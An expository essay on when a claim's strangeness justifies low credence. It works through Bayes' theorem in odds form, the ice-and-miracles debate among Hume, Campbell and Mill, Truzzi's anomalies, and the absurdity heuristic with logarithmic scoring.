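# Unfamiliarity and conflict with background knowledge as grounds for low credence

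## Strange conclusions and Bayes' theorem

Suppose that someone who has lived only in the lowland tropics, and has never seen a freezer, hears two reports from a traveller. One is that in some countries water becomes solid enough to walk on for part of the year. The other is that an inventor has built a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. Both reports will sound strange, perhaps equally so, but the first sounds strange only because the listener has never been anywhere cold. The machine would violate the conservation of energy, the law that energy changes form but never appears from nothing, which physicists have tested in a great many kinds of systems.

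The philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill both discussed the ice story, and Hume used it to distinguish what contradicts experience from what is only unlike it. The geologist David Deming points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that the listener would think ice violates the laws of nature, because the listener's understanding of those laws is based on a life without frost.

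People give strangeness as a reason for disbelieving claims as different as miracles, new physical effects and AI catastrophe (AI systems causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future). This reason can be very good or very weak, and probability theory offers a way to work out how much strangeness should lower someone's confidence in each case.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

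A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences depend on background knowledge (K), which is everything a reasoner has good grounds to accept before weighing the evidence at issue. The tropical listener's K includes no experience of winter, unlike a Norwegian's, so the two can reasonably start with different credences in the same sentence about water. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. For the listener, the evidence is the traveller's report.

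The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance. Even odds correspond to a credence of 0.5, and odds of 1 to 1,000 correspond to a credence of just under 0.001.

The remaining term is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, Bayes' theorem in odds form is

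$$\frac{P(C \mid E, K)}{P(\neg C \mid E, K)} = \frac{P(E \mid C, K)}{P(E \mid \neg C, K)} \times \frac{P(C \mid K)}{P(\neg C \mid K)}$$

The bar means "given" and ¬ means "not". In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. This follows from the ordinary form of the theorem, in which the posterior of C is P(E | C, K) × P(C | K) / P(E | K), and the posterior of not-C is the same expression with ¬C in place of C. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E | K), the overall probability of the evidence. This helps because P(E | K) is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes.

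If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, the posterior odds are 100 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 10, which is a credence of about 9%. For example, suppose a disease affects 100 people in a population of 100,100, and a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 0.9% of the healthy, so a positive result is 100 times as likely in someone who is ill. Testing everyone yields 90 positives among the ill and 900 among the healthy. A person who tests positive is therefore still ten times as likely to be healthy as ill.

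It would be a mistake to conclude that the test was worthless. It raised the credence from about 0.1% to about 9%, which is a large change, and a second positive from an independent test of the same quality would raise the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of illness. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. (If the same harmless antibody sets off both tests, the second result adds little.)

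The numerator of a likelihood ratio can never exceed 1, so a ratio of 1,000 requires evidence that would turn up at most once in a thousand times if the claim were false. If a test catches 90% of the ill and has a ratio of 100, catching all of them would raise the ratio only to about 111, while cutting the false positives to a tenth would raise it to 1,000. Showing that a claim fits the evidence very well does little to support it if the evidence would have been fairly common even if the claim were false.

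How far a given piece of evidence goes depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior odds | Posterior odds, likelihood ratio 100 | Posterior odds, likelihood ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 (91%) | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 (9%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10,000 (0.01%) | 1 to 100 (1%) |

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

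The astronomer Carl Sagan made this slogan famous in 1979, in a discussion of levitation, astral projection and visits by alien spacecraft. Shortly before, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi had written in *On the Extraordinary* that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." Pierre-Simon Laplace, one of the founders of probability theory, had expressed the idea in similar words in the early nineteenth century.

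Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calls the maxim "essentially a paraphrasing of Bayes's Theorem". On this reading, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are 1 to n, evidence with a likelihood ratio below n leaves the claim less probable than not. Physicists reason this way about energy conservation, the law that the inventor's machine would break. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), on the standard of proof in particle physics, gives the example of a claim that energy is not conserved when protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the data favoured that claim over its rival, physicists would be right to prefer the rival, because their prior for a failure of energy conservation is so low.

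On this Bayesian reading, the slogan is hard to dispute. It also avoids one of Deming's complaints, that science does not recognise separate types of evidence for ordinary and extraordinary claims. The same type of evidence multiplies the odds of every claim, and a claim that starts with lower odds needs a larger multiplier to reach the same final odds.

The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" doesn't settle which claims should start with low odds. The prior is an input to Bayes' theorem, and the theorem doesn't check it. Suppose two people agree that the evidence for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 100. One began with odds of 1 to 10 and now thinks the claim very probably true. The other began with odds of 1 to 1,000 and still thinks it probably false. Both have followed the slogan, and they disagree only about the prior, so if one of them quotes the slogan to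 the other, that only restates their disagreement.

Philosophers disagree about what should determine a prior, a question they call the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that it obeys the rules of probability, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. In practice, people do give reasons for their priors. The encyclopedia's article on inductive logic includes the simplicity of a hypothesis, whether someone has patched it together to fit the case, whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism, and how often things of that kind happen. A large amount of earlier data can also justify a strong prior, and *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), a paper on the statistics of searches for extraterrestrial life, connects such cases with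 Sagan's adage.

A prior should change if the reasons for it turn out to be wrong, even if there is no new evidence for the claim itself. Wright once gave a very low credence to the idea that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, assuming that such a species would have left obvious traces. Other researchers' work then persuaded Wright that the traces need not be obvious. Although nobody had found new evidence of such a species, Wright's prior rose to a level that was still low but "no longer very close to zero".

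Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and several writers who have tried to define it disagree. Truzzi, by Deming's account, equated the extraordinary with the unexpected, and conceded that how much an event surprises someone depends on that person's experience. Deming proposes a much narrower test, drawn from Hume, in which a claim is extraordinary only if a massive body of evidence directly contradicts it. Novelty alone never suffices. *Extraordinary claims*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, counts claims as extraordinary if they break deep causal generalisations or contain a lot of unsupported detail. It rejects two other common grounds, how extreme the consequences would be and how few people believe the claim.

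Laplace defined extraordinary events as those belonging to classes with very few members, but the size of the class doesn't settle how far to believe a report. His example was an urn of a million balls, all white except for one black. Suppose that a witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports that someone has drawn the black ball. The likelihood ratio is 99, so the odds that the ball is black are only about 1 to 10,000. Now suppose instead that the balls are numbered from 1 to a million and an equally reliable witness reports ball 482,117. The prior is again one in a million, but a mistaken witness could have named any of the other wrong numbers. If mistakes spread evenly over them, the chance of this particular false report is about one in 100 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 in favour. The first report is therefore very probably false and the second very probably true, even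 though the two events belong to equally small classes. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016), which calls the slogan "dangerously poorly-defined", argues that testimony in general should be judged by how probable it is that the witness would make that particular claim and be wrong.

The slogan has no agreed definition, and people have applied it very widely. Deming cites two geologists who invoked it against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact set off a cold period about 12,900 years ago, though Deming thinks significant evidence supports that hypothesis. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) blames the slogan's misuse for the shortage of money for research on signs of alien technology. The philosopher David Thorstad has applied it to predictions of very high existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, introduces these as claims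 that "most observers regard as extraordinary", a description that doesn't explain why they do. Some of these uses may well be right, but judging them requires asking why the claim in question seems strange.

### Four things that "strange" can mean

A claim may be strange only in that it is unfamiliar to the listener, who has not met or considered anything like it. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, McMahon gives the example that every living person inhales a few molecules of Julius Caesar's last breath each minute. This sounds incredible, but a textbook and some multiplication are enough to establish it. A breath contains roughly ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere has roughly that many times the volume of a breath, so once the air has mixed, each new breath contains about one of Caesar's molecules.

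"Strange" can also mean that a claim conflicts with accepted theory, so that if the claim is true, something well confirmed in K is false or much less probable. Hume's example was a piece of lead that hangs in the air when someone lets go of it.

Other claims seem strange because they lack a known mechanism, meaning a chain of causes, each of a kind known or argued to exist, that would produce the claimed event. One of the claims Sagan had in mind was that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. Its supporters had no accepted account of how a container's shape could affect a blade's edge.

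Finally, a claim may have no precedent, meaning that no earlier event fits a stated description of its kind. In 1900 nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in a machine heavier than air, although engineers already had engines and wings to work with and knew from birds that a body heavier than air could fly.

Many claims have more than one of these features. The machine that gives out more energy than it receives conflicts with physics and has no known mechanism or precedent. Most people would also find it unfamiliar. A patent examiner who has turned down fifty such designs would not, but the examiner's familiarity with the idea does not reduce the conflict with physics. Ice is real, even though for the tropical listener it is unfamiliar and has no precedent or known mechanism.

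Cold fusion, the claimed production of heat by nuclear fusion at around room temperature, is harder to classify. Deming argues that the claim is not extraordinary "simply because no one has done it before", which is fair as a point about precedent. But the claim also conflicts with standard nuclear physics, which predicts that fusion under those conditions would be far too slow to produce measurable heat.

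## Hume's distinction between what contradicts experience and what is only unlike it

The ice story predates Hume, as the philosopher of science John Earman shows in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Thomas More told a similar one in the sixteenth century, about a man in India who has seen only dark-skinned people and decides that white people would be against nature. The version Hume knew best probably came from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). In it, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam about Holland. The king believes him until he hears that water there gets hard enough in cold weather to bear an elephant, and then replies, "now I am sure you lie."

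Locke told the story to illustrate his view that the probability of a report depends on how well it conforms to the hearer's own knowledge and on how good the witnesses are. A hearer from the tropics has only the witnesses to go on.

By Hume's time the story had become part of a quarrel about miracles. In the late 1720s the clergyman Thomas Sherlock, defending the resurrection of Jesus, wrote that a man who had never seen ice could reject a hundred honest witnesses to frozen rivers on the same grounds that sceptics gave for rejecting the apostles. This was awkward for Hume, whose essay against miracles came out in 1748, because any objection in principle to believing testimony for a resurrection seems to apply equally to testimony for ice. Hume added a paragraph about ice in the 1750 edition, and then a further note that reached the printer so late that it had to go on the last page.

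### Marvels and miracles

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, divides events that are hard to believe into marvels and miracles. A marvel is only extraordinary, while a miracle violates a law of nature that "a firm and unalterable experience" has established. A healthy man's sudden death is unusual, but people have often seen it happen. A dead man coming back to life would be a miracle, because nobody has observed it "in any age or country". In C. D. Broad's (1917) examples, a lion in the Great Court of Trinity College, Cambridge, would be extraordinary, but a lion that entered Broad's rooms through the keyhole would be a miracle.

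Hume thought that strong testimony could establish a marvel. Against a miracle, he thought, experience supplies a "proof", which only a stronger proof could overcome. (Hence his maxim that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still.)

Hume treats ice as a marvel. In his paragraph of 1750, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly". The reports came from a state of nature the prince did not know and bore little analogy to anything he did know, so he rightly required very strong testimony. Hume wrote that they were "not contrary to his experience", but "not conformable to it" either. Paluch (1966) explains in *Hume and the Miraculous* that nothing in the prince's past could have prepared him for freezing water, but freezing doesn't contradict that past.

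In the later note, Hume tried to explain why the freezing of water does not contradict the experience of people who have never seen it. The people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they can't be sure what happens to it there. To count as a miracle, an event must go against uniform experience in cases where "all the circumstances are the same", and a Russian winter is a different circumstance. Hume admitted that a rational Indian would still have guessed wrong, because water stays fully liquid down to the freezing point and then turns solid, rather than hardening gradually as it cools.

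### Campbell's objection

George Campbell, a Scottish minister, replied in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762) that Hume had drawn a distinction without a difference. Campbell challenged readers to find one passage in which Hume uses "contrary to experience" to mean anything more than "never experienced". Hume's only reason for calling a resurrection a miracle is that nobody has observed one. The king of Siam could say the same of ice, since as far as he could learn, nobody had observed it in any age or country.

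Campbell thought the king had, if anything, a better case for doubting that water could freeze than we have for doubting a resurrection. Everyone has seen living bodies become lifeless, and a resurrection would reverse that familiar change, but the king had never seen water change between liquid and solid in either direction.

Campbell then turned Hume's note into a defence of miracles. He wrote that nobody now alive has experience of what happens when a person with a commission from God commands a dead man to rise. This too puts nature in an unknown situation, so by Hume's reasoning nobody can be positive about the result. The parody exposes a weakness in that reasoning, because anyone can protect any claim by adding a circumstance that nobody has tested. For example, the inventor of the energy-creating machine could say that no physicist has checked the conservation of energy in the workshop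 where the machine was built.

The reply to the inventor has to come from background knowledge (K) about which circumstances matter. The king of Siam presumably knew that metal melts in a furnace and hardens as it cools, and he may have seen coconut oil set on a cool morning. He therefore had grounds, apart from the ambassador's word, for thinking that temperature can determine whether a substance is liquid. Nobody has similar grounds for thinking that a workshop's address affects whether energy is conserved. Hume and Campbell disagreed about whether a divine commission is more like the temperature or the address. Campbell thought there was some presumption in favour of such a power, while Hume thought people could learn what a deity does only from the usual course of nature.

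### What "experience" has to mean

Earman makes Campbell's criticism more precise by asking what rule of induction Hume was using. He reads Hume as using a very simple rule, on which the probability that every A is a B is 1 once people have examined enough As and found that all of them are Bs. The rule's implications for the prince depend on whose observations count, and in what conditions.

If only the prince's own observations count, as Hume seems to assume in the paragraph of 1750, the rule gives solid water a probability of 0, because the prince has seen water many times and it has never been solid. He should then reject every report of ice, however many witnesses there are, and Hume has no basis for saying that strong testimony should convince him.

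The note, which mentions Muscovy, suggests that the observations of all mankind count. Ice is then no exception to uniform experience, since Muscovites see it every winter, but a resurrection still is one if the disputed reports are left out. These are the verdicts Hume wanted. But the prince can't apply the rule, because he knows what Muscovites have seen only through testimony, and he is trying to decide whether to believe that testimony. Campbell had made a related complaint, that the "uniform experience" of mankind is itself mostly testimony, and that histories are full of testimony to miracles. Earman adds a case in which even perfect access to everyone's experience would not help. If human beings arose in the hot climate of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice, and under the rule they should all have given ice a probability of 0.

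Hume's phrase about the same circumstances suggests a more careful rule, which covers only conditions like those people have observed. It allows the Sumatrans and the first humans to regard ice as possible. Earman objects that no two situations are alike in every respect, so no one can apply the rule without knowing which circumstances are relevant, and people can learn that only by induction. The prince's mistake was to assume that temperature was irrelevant. Banning reasoning beyond the observed range would not help, since all induction goes beyond what people have observed. The rule is still the most promising of Hume's ideas, because a reasoner often knows something about which circumstances matter, as the king did about temperature.

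Earman thinks no refinement of the rule will save Hume as long as it can give a law a probability of 1. Anything that contradicts such a law has prior odds of 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0, so no evidence could ever show that the law was wrong. (Laplace's rule of succession, by contrast, never gives a probability of 1 after a finite number of cases.) Now suppose the probability of a law L is slightly below 1. If a claim C would make L false, then

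$$P(C \mid K) \le 1 - P(L \mid K)$$

If the credence in a law is 0.999999, the credence in an exception can be as high as one in a million, the same as the chance that a given ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 million would make either the exception or the win very probable. The difference between a miracle and a marvel is then one of degree, and Earman asks why testimony should be able to establish marvels but never miracles.

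Hume may not have meant probability 1 by "proof". Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, argues that he meant the best support a factual claim can have, which is still short of certainty. Hume did say that the sun might fail to rise tomorrow. The text mostly favours Vanderburgh, since Hume writes of a stronger proof prevailing over a weaker one, and two incompatible claims can't both have a probability of 1. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, takes such passages to show that Hume's line between proof and probability was less sharp than it first appears. Hume also wrote that if authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, philosophers should accept the fact and look for its causes. Earman knows that some passages count against the simple rule, but can point to others, such as Hume's remark about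 the "absolute impossibility" of some well-attested cures in Paris.

If Vanderburgh is right, Hume was less dogmatic than Earman claims, but Earman's point about degree still holds. One can still define a miracle as a violation of a law and a marvel as something merely rare, but these definitions don't determine how improbable a particular miracle is, because that depends on how well confirmed the law is.

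Millican gives a better reason for keeping the two apart: people judge them unlikely on different grounds. A lottery win is improbable because of a known frequency, which is still correct after somebody wins. An exception to a law is improbable because the evidence for the law is good, and if the exception happened, the law as stated was wrong.

### Mill on new kinds of thing and broken laws

In *Of the Grounds of Disbelief*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill tried to rebuild Hume's distinction by taking "contrary to experience" to mean contrary to a known law of causation. People establish such a law by adding a cause to many different sets of conditions and finding that the same effect follows each time. A report contradicts the law only if it implies that the cause was present, that nothing counteracted it, and that the effect still failed to follow. A report of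 lead hanging in the air doesn't contradict the law of gravity if a thread was holding the lead up. So the first question is how likely it is that a counteracting cause was present at that time and place. Mill applied this even to miracles. For someone who already believes in a being with power over nature, that being's will could be the counteracting cause, and the only improbability is that it acted on this occasion.

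Most travellers' tales are different, because they report a new kind of thing. Flying fish, the platypus and ice all went against regularities that people had noticed without knowing their cause. Mill says that a new kind is in itself "not in the slightest degree incredible". One should reject the report only if it would be more surprising that the thing had gone unnoticed there until now than that the witnesses were mistaken or lying. A strange fish from an unexplored sea is therefore easier to believe in than one from the Thames.

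How strongly to disbelieve depends, for Mill, on the breadth of the generalisation that the report contradicts:

| What the report contradicts | Example | Mill's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, although the odds were against it beforehand | A fair die showed an ace | Believe a credible witness |
| A narrow generalisation about kinds of thing | Flying fish | Suspend judgement until others confirm it |
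| A very broad generalisation about kinds of thing | An animal with a structure unlike that of all known animals | Disbelieve, unless a better-established law supports the report |
| A law of causation, with no counteracting cause | A known cause acts unopposed and its effect doesn't follow | Disbelieve, unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn the law |
| The laws of number, or the law that every event has a cause | Two and two make five | Disbelieve absolutely |

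Breadth matters because a broad generalisation has had more chances to fail. People who believed that fish can't fly had seen fish from only a few coasts, so exceptions could easily have lived elsewhere. A generalisation about the structure of all animals rests on a vast number and variety of observations, so exceptions would probably have turned up.

On this view, the king of Siam should have suspended judgement and waited for confirmation "from other unconnected sources". The odds form of Bayes' theorem can illustrate this. Suppose the king's knowledge of metals and oils justifies prior odds of 1 to 100 for solid water, and the word of a sober ambassador has a likelihood ratio of 50. The posterior odds are 1 to 2, a credence of about 33%. On these numbers, Hume's prince did nothing wrong by merely refusing to believe the first reports, but Locke's king was far too confident when he said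 "I am sure you lie". A second report of the same quality, from a traveller with no connection to the ambassador, would raise the odds to 25 to 1.

Earman thinks Mill repeated Hume's error, since Mill says that people should disbelieve "totally" anything that contradicts a complete induction. That is a fair criticism of the word "totally", and of the bottom row of the table if people learned the law of causation from experience. Mill did allow that people must give up a law if the experiments behind it are more likely to be faulty than the evidence against it. The order of the rows doesn't depend on total disbelief, because someone who never gives a law of nature a probability of 1 can still be more confident of broad, well-tested laws than of generalisations about fish.

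The same report can move from one row to another as knowledge grows. Mill put ice with the new kinds because no law of causation known to the king ruled it out. A physicist today can explain freezing by the forces between water molecules, so a report that water had stayed liquid in a hard frost would now need a special explanation, such as dissolved salt.

### Improbable beforehand, credible when reported

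The top row of the table is Mill's answer to an argument by Campbell. Campbell imagined living near a ferry that had crossed the river and returned safely a thousand times. A stranger now tells him seriously that he has just seen it sink. Most people would take this as probable evidence that the boat was lost, and Campbell concluded that past experience counts for very little against a witness.

Mill replied that Campbell had confused the improbability of a guess being right with the improbability of a reported fact being true. The odds are five to one against throwing an ace with a fair die, and they may be ten thousand to one against a particular man having died yesterday. A guess that either had happened would probably be wrong, but a credible witness is enough to establish either one. Events like these, including the sinking of a ferry, happen in a certain proportion of cases, so a report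 of one doesn't contradict anything learned from experience.

The arithmetic supports Mill, for the same reason as with the numbered balls in the urn. If a witness reads dice correctly 95% of the time and is equally likely to report any of the five wrong faces when mistaken, a report of an ace has a likelihood ratio of 95, which turns odds of 1 to 5 into 19 to 1. The prior odds of the death are far lower, but an ordinary acquaintance would falsely announce that a particular man died yesterday much less often than once in ten thousand days. An event's low frequency does matter when false reports of it are common, as with the test for a rare disease.

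At the end of the chapter, Mill said that one must estimate in each case how likely the witness would be to give this testimony if it were untrue. This probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and Mill used the point to criticise Laplace's example of the single odd-coloured ball in an urn. Laplace assumed that a witness who misreports numbers one time in ten would misreport colours just as often. Mill thought that a witness who had to distinguish only two colours might be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

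Mill's own example was a regiment of 999 Englishmen and one Frenchman, in which one man has been killed. If a witness says it was the Frenchman, people would believe it as readily as if he had named John Thompson, one of the Englishmen, because a mistaken or lying witness could have named any of the thousand men. It is a striking coincidence that the dead man was the only Frenchman, but this gives little reason to doubt the witness.

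### Surprise to the public and surprise to theory

In the 1978 essay on "extraordinary proof", Truzzi applied a similar distinction to the paranormal. Truzzi equated the extraordinary with the unexpected, as Deming says, but also distinguished what is unexpected to most people (a general anomaly) from what is unexpected given the scientific knowledge of the time (a theoretical anomaly). An adult 30 inches tall would amaze the public, although scientists know that such people are possible. An animal that science had declared extinct would astonish a zoologist but not the local people who had seen it for years. Truzzi thought that scientists should decide how much proof to demand based on the degree of theoretical anomaly.

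Truzzi complained that many scientists ranked paranormal claims in the wrong order. They found telepathy more reasonable than Bigfoot, the large ape that some people believe lives in North American forests, apparently because monsters sound sillier. But a new ape would only add a species to zoology, while telepathy would require psychologists and physiologists to rethink a great deal. Precognition (knowledge of future events that isn't inferred) might even require physicists to change their ideas of space and time.

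This ranking holds up well as a measure of how much accepted theory each claim would upset, and it agrees with Mill's table. Bigfoot would be a new kind of animal, while precognition would seem to involve an event having effects before it happened, which comes close to breaking the law of causation. Telepathy is harder to place. Truzzi says that it need not change physics much, which is true if thoughts travel by a faint signal of a known kind, but much less obvious if they pass through any barrier over any distance.

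The ranking is a less reliable guide to which claims are likely to be true. Mill asked whether a new kind could have gone undiscovered for so long in that place. A breeding population of large apes would leave bodies and bones, and North America has many hunters, roads and automatic cameras. Decades of searching have not produced a single specimen. This is a strong reason to doubt that Bigfoot exists, and it does not depend on zoological theory. Truzzi was right that Bigfoot is less revolutionary than telepathy, but he was too quick to infer that it is also less unlikely.

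Truzzi's remarks on Michel Gauquelin show that how far a claim conflicts with background knowledge can depend on its exact content. Gauquelin reported correlations between the positions of planets at people's births and their later careers. One critic thought these less likely than telepathy, and Truzzi suspected that the association with astrology was the reason. Merely claiming that a correlation exists conflicts with very little, since some third factor, or errors in the birth records, might produce it. The claim that planets influence careers would conflict with a good deal of physics and biology.

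### A definition of conflict

Hume was right that ice and levitating lead are hard to believe for different reasons, but his phrase "contrary to experience" was too vague to express the difference. Conflict with background knowledge K is a clearer idea and can be defined exactly using probabilities. A claim C conflicts with K if, for some statement L, P(L | K) is close to 1 and P(L | C, K) is much lower. The conflict is stronger the better confirmed L is and the more C would lower its probability.

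Whether L is well confirmed depends on the conditions in which people have tested it, and on what K implies about other conditions. The prince had excellent evidence that water is liquid in warm weather, and the existence of ice doesn't weaken that evidence. Ice would refute the statement that water is liquid at every temperature, but the prince had never tested this in the cold, and the fact that molten metal hardens as it cools counted against it. The report of ice therefore conflicted only weakly, if at all, with his K. The same is true of the first humans in Africa, who had no one from a cold climate to ask.

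Campbell complained that Hume had nothing to set against a resurrection except that nobody had observed one. Since Hume's time, physiologists have learned a good deal about how brain cells break down without oxygen, so a report that a man revived after three days dead now conflicts with that knowledge as well as with the record of past deaths.

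## What unfamiliarity alone shows

The claim about the energy-creating machine will probably feel absurd to a physicist, who knows that it feels that way because it conflicts with the conservation of energy. That conflict is a good reason for a very low credence, but the feeling is not a second reason, because it comes from the same knowledge.

Someone in the tropics who hears about ice for the first time finds the claim unfamiliar, but that feeling doesn't come from a conflict with their background knowledge. How much the feeling alone should lower their credence depends on what produces it.

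### Strangeness as evidence

Let S be the statement that a claim C feels strange to a particular listener. S changes the odds of C only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Suppose K already contains every reason behind the feeling. Then someone who knows K can predict the feeling equally well whether C is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and

$$P(C \mid K, S) = P(C \mid K)$$

(Tiredness or a bad mood may also contribute to the feeling, but they have nothing to do with C.)

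This assumes a listener who can survey all of K, which nobody can do. People forget some of what they have good grounds to accept, and they learn some of it through practice and can't put it into words. Suppose an antiques dealer looks at a chair that the seller dates to 1720 and feels that something is wrong with it, but can't say what. Over their career, the dealer has had this feeling about 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine pieces, so its likelihood ratio for a genuine chair is 1/6. If the dealer's odds that the chair was genuine were 3 to 1 before the feeling, they should now be 1 to 2, a credence of 33%.

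The dealer then turns the chair over and finds machine-made screws, which are 100 times as common in fakes as in genuine chairs. If the screws caused the feeling, the odds should now be 3 to 100, and the dealer shouldn't also divide them by six for the feeling. If the dealer had instead realised that the chair looked odd only because it resembled one in a disliked uncle's house, the odds should have gone back to 3 to 1.

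The dealer's feeling is useful because it draws on experience of thousands of chairs. The tropical listener would have a similar feeling about nearly every report of winter, true or false, so the likelihood ratio of that feeling is close to 1. This is why Truzzi was right to care more about what surprises scientists than about what surprises the public.

### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, discusses the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that the less an event resembles what typically happens, the less probable it is. The heuristic often works (almost no objects fall upwards, for example), but Yudkowsky describes three situations where it misleads.

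Unfamiliarity misleads people who know the underlying laws but trust their surface impression instead. Anyone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and how fast, should believe the calculation, however odd a rising object seems. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for promising, while selling shares, that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years, a claim described as "absurd". Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris by radio in 1915.

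More generally, a surface impression can lead people to ignore abstract information. Yudkowsky's example is people who can't accept studies finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, because it seems obvious that medicine cures. This is less clear than the balloon example, since people may also have good reasons to doubt the studies.

Finally, surface regularities may not last for the period being forecast. Yudkowsky thinks they usually do not when that period is fifty years or more, although deeper regularities last longer. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century violated conservation of energy, which physicists knew about in 1850. One reader replied that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it then, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

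Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries the heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". A maximum-entropy forecast spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, so it gives 50% to each answer to a yes-or-no question.

A reader objected that the absurd-sounding things that happened are "a highly self-selected sample". People remember that radio and aeroplanes once sounded absurd, and forget the absurd-sounding predictions that came to nothing. To judge the heuristic, one would need all the predictions people made in 1900, including the failures.

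### Scoring the heuristic

If one of ten absurd-sounding predictions comes true, a forecaster who gave each of them 1% still did better than one who said "I don't know" and gave each 50%. The first forecaster gave a probability of 0.01 to the success and 0.99 to each of the nine failures, which multiply to about 0.009 for the whole set of results. The second gave the same results a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The 1% forecaster therefore gave what happened about nine times the probability that the 50% forecaster did.

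The logarithmic score makes this comparison for any number of forecasts. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. All scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their real credences.

With natural logarithms, a 50% forecast scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, whatever happens. A 1% forecast scores ln 0.99, or −0.010, if the prediction fails, and ln 0.01, or −4.605, if it comes true. If a share f of the predictions come true, the 1% forecasts score better on average when

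$$-4.605f - 0.010(1-f) > -0.693$$

Solving this gives f < 0.683/4.595, or about 0.149. Giving 1% to every absurd-sounding prediction therefore beats giving 50% unless more than about 15% of them come true. The threshold is lower for people who dismiss predictions more firmly:

| Credence given to every absurd-sounding prediction | Share that must come true before 50% does better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
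| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| One in a million | 5% |
| 0 | Any at all |

Neither Yudkowsky nor the readers counted how many such predictions came true, but 15% seems far too high a success rate for everything that would have sounded absurd in 1900. One reader remembered a list of predictions from that year, perhaps half of which were right or nearly right. That list was a selection too, since whoever wrote it chose developments that seemed likely.

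Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong about people who call a prediction absurd and mean it has a 1% chance. It is right about those who mean it is impossible, because a single success gives them a score of minus infinity. A forecaster can also beat "I don't know" and still be badly overconfident. If one prediction in ten comes true, giving each a 10% chance does about four times better than giving each 1%. Another reader noted that each surprise puts the 1% forecaster behind by a factor of ten, far more than the forecaster gains on the nine failures.

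"I don't know" need not mean 50%, either. Ten people may make ten incompatible predictions about how most people will travel to work a century from now. Someone with no idea which is right can't give each 50%, because the probabilities would add up to 500%. Spreading the probability evenly gives each prediction at most 10%.

A further comment noted that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is extremely low, perhaps below one in a thousand. The commenter thought that a lack of surface plausibility is some evidence against a prediction but can never justify such a low probability for a distant date. The scores support this view, because the penalty for a surprise keeps growing as the forecast approaches zero, while the reward for being right hardly changes.

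### When to stop investigating

The blogger Scott Alexander defends sometimes treating absurdity as a reason for doubt in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader had worried about the post. Alexander took this seriously, partly because he believes some things that many people find absurd, including the multiverse and the danger from AI.

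His defence is that every argument eventually relies on a judgement of absurdity. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, the plan could still work if the Saudis can build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but he would still be assuming that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology. People have to question some assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

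Alexander thinks writers can usually stop at the first point that readers accept, but not when people disagree about the question. When he was young, he read a book of supposed evidence for extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found only ridicule.

Someone thinking alone has no readers to object, and could end up like the man who rejects evolution because he thinks it's obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans. Alexander calls his advice for this case mediocre. He suggests listening when trusted people challenge a judgement, and occasionally investigating a claim in depth even when the answer seems certain. He also recommends keeping a record of predictions. If things a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing claims too soon, and would get a better logarithmic score by answering 50% every time.

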